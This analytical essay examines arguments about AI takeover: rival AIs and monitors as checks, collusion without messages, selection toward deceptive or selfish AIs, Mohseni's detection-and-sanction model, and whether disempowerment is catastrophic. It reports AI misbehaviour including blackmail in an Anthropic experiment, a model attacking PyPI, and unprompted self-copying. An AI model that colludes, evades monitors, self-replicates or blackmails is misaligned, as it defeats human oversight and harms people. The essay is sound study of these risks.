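| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary, until at least January | Anthropic | Gives researchers a little more time to prevent misalignment |
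| Police, secure networks and the power to disconnect machines | Already exist, with uneven quality | Any attacker, human or AI | Can stop the AI directly if people notice in time and it isn't too strong |

Rules for developers work best before an AI can act against people. A government that blocks a training run only has to be stronger than the company, so stopping a superintelligence at that stage would be no harder than stopping a weaker AI. But officials would have to recognize the danger before they could observe the finished AI, and they would also have to block every other developer that could build something similar.

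## Rival AIs and competition as checks

A misaligned AI that got past regulators and police might still face other AIs as capable as itself. They could report it, defend the systems it attacked or take its customers. The constraint premise therefore also requires that neither rival AIs nor competition between their makers would restrain it.

### Whether one AI gets far ahead

Bostrom could leave rivals out of his argument because he assumes that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. If one system can take over the world whatever anyone else does, the goals of weaker systems hardly matter. Carlsmith notes that in a very simple model, where growth keeps accelerating, any small lead eventually becomes arbitrarily large, but he doesn't think this holds in more realistic models.

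Suppose AI's ability is doubling every 18 months and one company is three months ahead of another, which makes its AI about 12% more capable. If the doubling time stays the same, so does the 12% gap. But if every improvement makes the next one easier, so that the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one half as long as the one before, the leader's AI will be about four times as capable as its rival's after 35 months, and the gap will keep widening.

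By December 2026 no company had gained that kind of lead, and several had models of similar strength. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, an Anthropic model was the first to succeed and an OpenAI model was the latest. Hacking is only one skill, and companies may have stronger models that outsiders can't test. Still, anyone who defends the constraint premise has to explain why rivals wouldn't help.

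### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that superintelligent abilities don't have to belong to a single agent. He describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a document. Developing new services is itself a service, so AI could greatly speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

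In the paperclip factory, one service might forecast zinc prices, another might place the orders and a third might check the accounts. Together they could run the factory as well as a single AI could, but none would have a goal beyond its own task, so none would have much use for survival or extra zinc. Drexler points out that the orthogonality thesis supports this picture, because it allows a highly intelligent system to have goals that are limited in time and resources. But he expects a system of services to drift toward acquiring resources, roughly as a plant grows toward light, even if no part of it has that goal.

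He also thinks people can easily stop question-answering AIs from colluding. They would use AIs with different knowledge and roles, and have some compete to propose solutions and others compete to find flaws. The critics would have no memory of earlier rounds, so they would have little reason to do favors.

In a follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler says language models fit his picture fairly well, since people adapt one general model to many narrow jobs. But he concedes that such models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. People have now built them. Claude Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, for example, looked much more like the work of an agent than that of a narrow service such as translation. Drexler is right that memory and communication between models are optional, but a customer who wants an AI to finish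 a week's work will usually want both.

### When rivals might act together

Powerful agents might still check one another if they want different things. An AI that wants to calculate pi has no reason to let another AI turn its computers into paperclips. Dung's extra survival story, in which many misaligned AIs each prevent the others from taking over, relies on this conflict of goals.

Rival AIs would not check one another if they joined forces, but to do so they must be able to cooperate and must prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people. Carlsmith points out that AIs with different goals would have to divide the winnings, so each would get less than if it had won alone. He asks why a large group of people doesn't steal the belongings of a man called Bob. Law and conscience are part of the answer, but the theft would also be hard to organize, each thief's share would be small,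 and the group has no particular reason to choose Bob.

AIs may not need much organizing to cooperate, though. A monitor and the AI it watches could collude without exchanging messages if each correctly predicts what the other will do.

The AIs could also turn on people independently, but then the timing matters. Suppose two AIs will each go rogue at a random moment in the next ten years, and people can cope with only one at a time. If people need six months to bring the first under control, there is about a 10% chance that the second will go rogue before they finish. If they need two years, the chance is 36%. But the moments may not be random. If people are likely to respond to the first rebellion by retraining every other AI, a misaligned AI has a reason to act before they retrain it.

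Shared faults make both kinds of failure more likely. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both. If the second is a copy of the first, the full 10% may get past both. Carlsmith expects some faults to recur across generations of a model, and even across models that different companies trained with similar techniques. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had almost identical blackmail rates in the main version of Anthropic's experiment.

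Copies of an AI don't necessarily make good allies, though. If each copy wants power for itself in particular, the copies are rivals, like clones of a psychopath. They can therefore share an indifference to people without sharing a goal that would make them cooperate.

### What a balance leaves out

AIs can deter one another from war and still attack humanity. Suppose a paperclip AI, a chess AI and humanity each hold 100 tonnes of zinc. A war between the two AIs would destroy 150 of their 200 tonnes, so neither attacks the other. Humanity is weaker than either AI. Neither could defeat humanity if the other AI defended it, but the two together would certainly win, and the war would destroy only 20 tonnes. The AIs could then split humanity's remaining 80 tonnes and end up with 140 each.

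People could try to break up the alliance by offering the chess AI 50 tonnes to defend them. It would then have 150, and people would keep 50. But the paperclip AI can offer it 60 of the 80 tonnes they would seize and still gain 20. If the AIs can make binding deals with each other, people can be sure of peace only by giving the AIs at least 80 tonnes in total, because they can get that much by attacking. If the AIs can't trust each other, a much smaller bribe might work.

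Something similar happened to Poland in the late eighteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves partly by dividing the country. The AIs in the example might hold back if each feared that the other would come out of the war stronger. Rivals can also protect people by giving them somewhere to flee, as in Thompson's second game, but only if people have something the rival wants.

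### Whether competition breeds selfish AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would make the problem worse. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, he starts from three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AIs meet all three, because companies produce many models, copy some far more than others and base new ones on old ones.

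Hendrycks expects companies and governments to choose whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. For instance, if a purchasing AI that misleads suppliers gets cheaper zinc than an honest one, more factories will use it. This route to selfish AI differs from instrumental convergence because no AI has to work out that power would be useful.

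The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that these three conditions are also true of dog breeding. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. So far people have decided which AIs to develop and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

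They add that commercial competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures, exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, helped to bankrupt the company. But they don't equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AIs to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

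The comparison with airlines works best for faults that customers notice. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to attack has a perfect safety record until then. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection can't explain how it became selfish. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help much against the constraint premise, which is about what would stop AIs that are already misaligned. Flawed training could make an AI selfish, and its skill at hiding this could then help it spread.

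Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex AI only by its behavior and may miss rare disasters. If an AI does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it.

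They also cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. They accept that evolution didn't cause the copying, but think such copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. That would be very hard to achieve for models that anyone can download.

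In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry is less worried about downloadable models. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, with different tastes and no central plan, have bred many different varieties of crops and dogs. He thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, and that any attempt to wipe them out would favor the ones best at evading it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. But parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

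In a footnote, he admits that humans are an exception, because our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals. But he argues that those animals could not match humans in intelligence, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. His optimism therefore depends on some AIs being both strong enough to fight feral ones and loyal enough to do so.

### How heavy the sanctions must be

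Mohseni has a model that shows when selection would favor AIs that leave people nothing. He assumes that each variant of an AI spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves people a share *a* and keeps the rest. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but it has a chance *q* of being caught, in which case it loses a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when

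σ*q* < *a*,

which means that the average sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to people, monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs, and each one caught loses half its resources. Misaligned AIs then lose 15% on average, so they keep 85% while aligned ones keep 80%, and the misaligned ones gradually take over. If monitors catch 60% instead, misaligned AIs keep only 70% on average and die out.

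A sanction can be any kind of loss, such as a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it, so domestication is a case of heavy sanctions. If developers delete every misaligned variant they catch, they need to catch only slightly more than one in five. But if a variant has already copied itself onto computers they don't control, they may catch it often and still impose very little loss on it. In this model, the more aligned AIs leave to people, the heavier the sanctions must be to protect those AIs from misaligned competitors. If they left people only 5%, a sanction of just over 5% would be enough.

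The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population, and Mohseni assumes that misaligned ones don't catch anybody. If a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls from *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). This creates a tipping point at

*z* = 1 − *a* / (σ*q*₀).

With *a* = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.8, the tipping point is 50%.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Average sanction | Misaligned AIs keep | Aligned AIs keep | What happens |
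|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 24% | 76% | 80% | Misaligned AIs die out |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% | No change |
| 60% | 32% | 16% | 84% | 80% | Misaligned AIs take over |

A few misaligned AIs can't invade this population gradually. But if most of the AIs are copies of one model, a single bad update could make 60% of them misaligned at once, and they would then take over.

One very well-aligned AI wouldn't solve the problem either. Mohseni shows that when several AIs support people, those that care most about people give the most, while those that care less keep their resources and grow. If any AI with resources cares too little, the share that people receive eventually falls to or below what they need to maintain their old standard of living.

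These results depend on the assumption that AIs spread by keeping resources. If people can direct work and computing power to the AIs that treat them well, aligned AIs may grow faster even though they give more of their resources away. Mohseni would count the other AIs' loss of business as a sanction, which would work only while people still had business worth competing for.

He recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Buying them from another company may not be enough, because models trained in similar ways can share the same faults. The monitors would also need to be trained differently, or be human.

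## Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Suppose the factory AI gets past the police and its rivals and takes permanent control of the world. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to people next and on what makes a future good or bad. There are three broad possibilities:

1. Extinction: everyone dies.
2. Survival in bad conditions: some people live on, but they have no control over their future and lack much of what they need for a decent life.
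3. Comfort under AI rule: people are healthy, well fed and free in their private lives, but AIs make all the big decisions.

Nearly everyone would call the first two terrible, so the value premise is easiest to deny in the third case.

Loss of control also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. An AI that does all of a country's accounting hasn't disempowered anyone in this sense if voters can still replace it.

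### One word for several outcomes

People often use an argument for one of these outcomes to support another. The argument that power is useful for almost any goal shows at most that people would lose power, but a reader who accepts it may expect extinction. Extinction would follow if Soares is right that an AI would surround the Sun with solar collectors, because people would freeze.

The word "disempowerment" can cover people who live comfortably under AI rule as well as people whom AIs oppress or kill. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung gives extinction as an example of the permanent disempowerment he predicts. Because the word is so broad, an author can defend the mild claim while readers worry about the severe one.

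An AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt that everyone would die. It doesn't follow that people would keep control, because a spared population might have no say in anything.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains the second kind, and so do the patients, who can do more once they are well. Instrumental convergence is about the second kind. So it's a mistake to infer directly that if AIs gain power, people must lose it.

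Bales discusses three ways people could still lose power. In domination, AIs exercise illegitimate power over people. (A basketball coach who trains a willing team has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.) In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization.

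| Form | When it is most likely | Could people still live well? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AIs can control people, still need their work or fear their resistance, and do better by force than by trade | Perhaps, if the AIs use their power lightly |
| Incapacitation | AIs have open-ended goals and can take nearly all resources | No |
| Disenfranchisement | AIs have large-scale, open-ended goals and control most resources | Yes, if the AIs leave them enough |

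The conditions for domination are narrow. A weak AI can't control people, and a very strong one may gain nothing from their work and face no threat from them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone and allows that it may not exist. Incapacitation doesn't depend on this zone, because an AI that takes all the farmland can starve people without controlling them.

Bales mostly doesn't address which of these forms of losing control are bad. Incapacitation is plainly bad, but disenfranchisement is harder to judge. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. He also imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. In that case, people might flourish but have a say in almost nothing that happens.

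He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AIs, and that the case for expecting such AIs is speculative. AI has become much more capable since he wrote that in 2024, but his argument also depends on AIs having open-ended goals, and there is still little direct evidence that they do.

### Carlsmith's last step

Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically have. After a takeover, the future would depend on goals that nobody meant to give the AIs. Carlsmith sees no good reason to assume that these goals would lead to a valuable future.

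The definition is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and that humanity, if it stays in control, has a 50% chance of reaching it and otherwise gets a future worth 0. A future under human control is then worth 50 on average. The factory AI has a 2% chance of creating the best future and otherwise creates one worth 1, so a future under its control is worth about 3 on average.

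If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because the AI could create that future if it wanted to. Carlsmith compares this to his own ability to jump out of a window, which is something he could do but won't. If we instead define potential as the average across possible futures, the takeover has destroyed 94% of it. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but it oddly implies that a discovery in astronomy could count as an existential catastrophe, since the average would fall if astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than we thought.

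On the second reading, the premise also compares the future after a takeover with the future under human control. Someone who expects people to use their freedom badly, so that a future under human control is worth 4 on average, will think the takeover destroys only a quarter of the value. Anyone who gives a figure as high as 95% is therefore assuming that humanity would do fairly well if it stayed in control.

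Carlsmith objects to AIs forcing people to share power with them when those people haven't chosen to and don't yet understand what is at stake. He doesn't claim that people have a deep right to rule over AIs forever, and he thinks that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative.

This is a good reason to resist a takeover, but it supports the value premise only indirectly. If AIs seized power and happened to build exactly the world that people would have chosen after long reflection, they would have wronged people without making the future less valuable. Choice matters to the premise mainly because people who choose carefully are more likely to get a good future than people who must accept whatever goals flawed training produced.

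### Living well under AIs

One could deny the premise by arguing that people could be happy without being in charge. Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization and don't think this has ruined their lives. If the AIs provided good homes and doctors and otherwise left people alone, many might barely notice the change. Cappelen and colleagues count a future like this as survival.

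Such comfort would last only as long as it suited the AIs' goals. If those goals changed, or if the AIs found a better use for the land, people could do nothing about it. Some philosophers think that being at someone's mercy is bad even if that person never does any harm. Bales notes that on this view, people would be dominated as soon as AIs could control them.

People might also miss out on a great deal. Suppose a flourishing civilization on Earth is worth 1 and the galaxy has room for a billion more like it. If their value adds up, people who keep only Earth have lost nearly everything they could have had. But if each further civilization adds much less than the one before, those people may have kept most of what matters. Bales raises this question of whether morality is "insatiable" but leaves it open.

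No fact about AI will settle whether living comfortably under AI rule would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their near descendants can reasonably deny that it would be, but she would still have to show that the AIs would provide that comfort and keep providing it.

### AIs as successors

Another reply is that the future could be good even if people had no part in it. Ord's definition allows for this, since he counts any new moral agents we create as part of "humanity". Thorstad says one possible reason to reject Carlsmith's last step is that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

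*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point in reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AIs could be better in all these respects, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This may well be true of aligned AIs, but the value premise is about misaligned AIs that took power from people who didn't want to give it up. Extending the point to them would require a separate reason to think they had good values.

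Carlsmith considers whether all sufficiently intelligent agents might come to want the same things because those things are right. The orthogonality thesis, which is only about which minds are possible, doesn't rule this out, but he finds it implausible. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to try to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it knows what people mean by "good". AIs might also be kind because cooperation benefits them, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on this when they are much stronger than we are.

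It is harder to dismiss the idea that AIs might have valuable lives whatever their goals. A universe with a trillion paperclip-making AIs would contain an enormous amount of happiness if they all enjoyed their work, but none if they felt nothing. Carlsmith says we have very little idea which artificial systems deserve moral concern. Given that, 5% seems a rather small allowance for all the ways AIs might make the future good.

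Even so, this isn't a reason to let a takeover happen. Bales observes that if a large population of AIs with moral status already existed, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that we should create them.

### People who never exist

Much of what humanity stands to lose is future lives, and some philosophers deny that their absence would be a loss. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should want to make people happy but be neutral about making more happy people. On this view, if humanity died out, the people who would have been born later would miss nothing, because they would never exist. David Benatar went further in a 2006 book, arguing that coming into existence is always a harm, which implies that it would be better if nobody else were born.

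These views don't make a takeover acceptable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, or roughly 4 billion. Someone who agrees with Narveson may not call this an existential catastrophe, but it would still be far worse than any war in history. The views also don't make a takeover less bad if people survive in misery. Most philosophers who are neutral about creating happy people think it is bad to create people who will suffer, and people could be born into such misery for centuries.

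Someone with a view like Narveson's can still think the end of humanity would be bad. Johann Frick, whom Thorstad cites along with Narveson, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives us a reason to want it to survive even if adding happy people doesn't make the world better.

This objection is also hard to combine with the one about successors. Happy AIs can make up for the loss of humanity only if creating happy beings makes the world better, and in that case the absence of future people is a loss. A skeptic who is unsure whether creating happy beings makes the world better can still doubt that the distant future would be worse, but if creating them doesn't make the world better, even a trillion happy AIs would do nothing to make up for the people they killed.

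### Separate probabilities

A single probability of "doom" is hard to interpret because people disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic. Two people could give different probabilities even if they agreed on how likely each outcome is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that AI takes over. If it does, she thinks there is a 25% chance that humans go extinct, a 25% chance that they survive in bad conditions, and a 50% chance that they live comfortably. Her probability of existential catastrophe is 20% if every takeover counts, 10% if takeovers that leave humans comfortable don't count, and 5% if only extinction counts.

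The best-known survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the survey asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

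Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective. In reply to such worries, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey used four versions of the question and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, which suggests that the exact wording made little difference. But all four versions were about extinction or something similar, so the answers don't show how many researchers expected people to survive.

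The confusion gets worse when people repeat the figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Paul Christiano alongside estimates of extinction risk, though it also warns that people define "doom" in different ways. Christiano's 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most people dying within those ten years, and 11% to most people dying because of a takeover. So he thought that if AI took over, there was about an even chance that most people would survive.

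Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also separates control from extinction. He estimated both from sets of broadly comparable events, and the expected share of the world controlled by AI was far larger than the probability of extinction. He places existential risk somewhere between the two, which makes sense if only some losses of control are catastrophic. He calls the exercise rough and doesn't recommend treating the results as final.

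Greenblatt's figures, including his 25% for extinction, all assume that a takeover has happened. Even if humanity survived one, he thinks about 35% of people would die on average. He counts some fates as deaths that others might not, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they approve of it. He also expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if nobody dies, so he would still worry about losing control if he expected few deaths.

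In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks an outcome where about half of humanity dies is unlikely, because people would fight back and the AI would either lose early or have a reason to finish them off. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until those systems fail, and then deaths soar. He compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody but often kill everyone on board when they are fatal.

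He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He can get that figure only by counting none of the 63% as takeovers, so it leaves out any takeover in which the AIs spare nearly everyone. The value premise is most in doubt in those cases.
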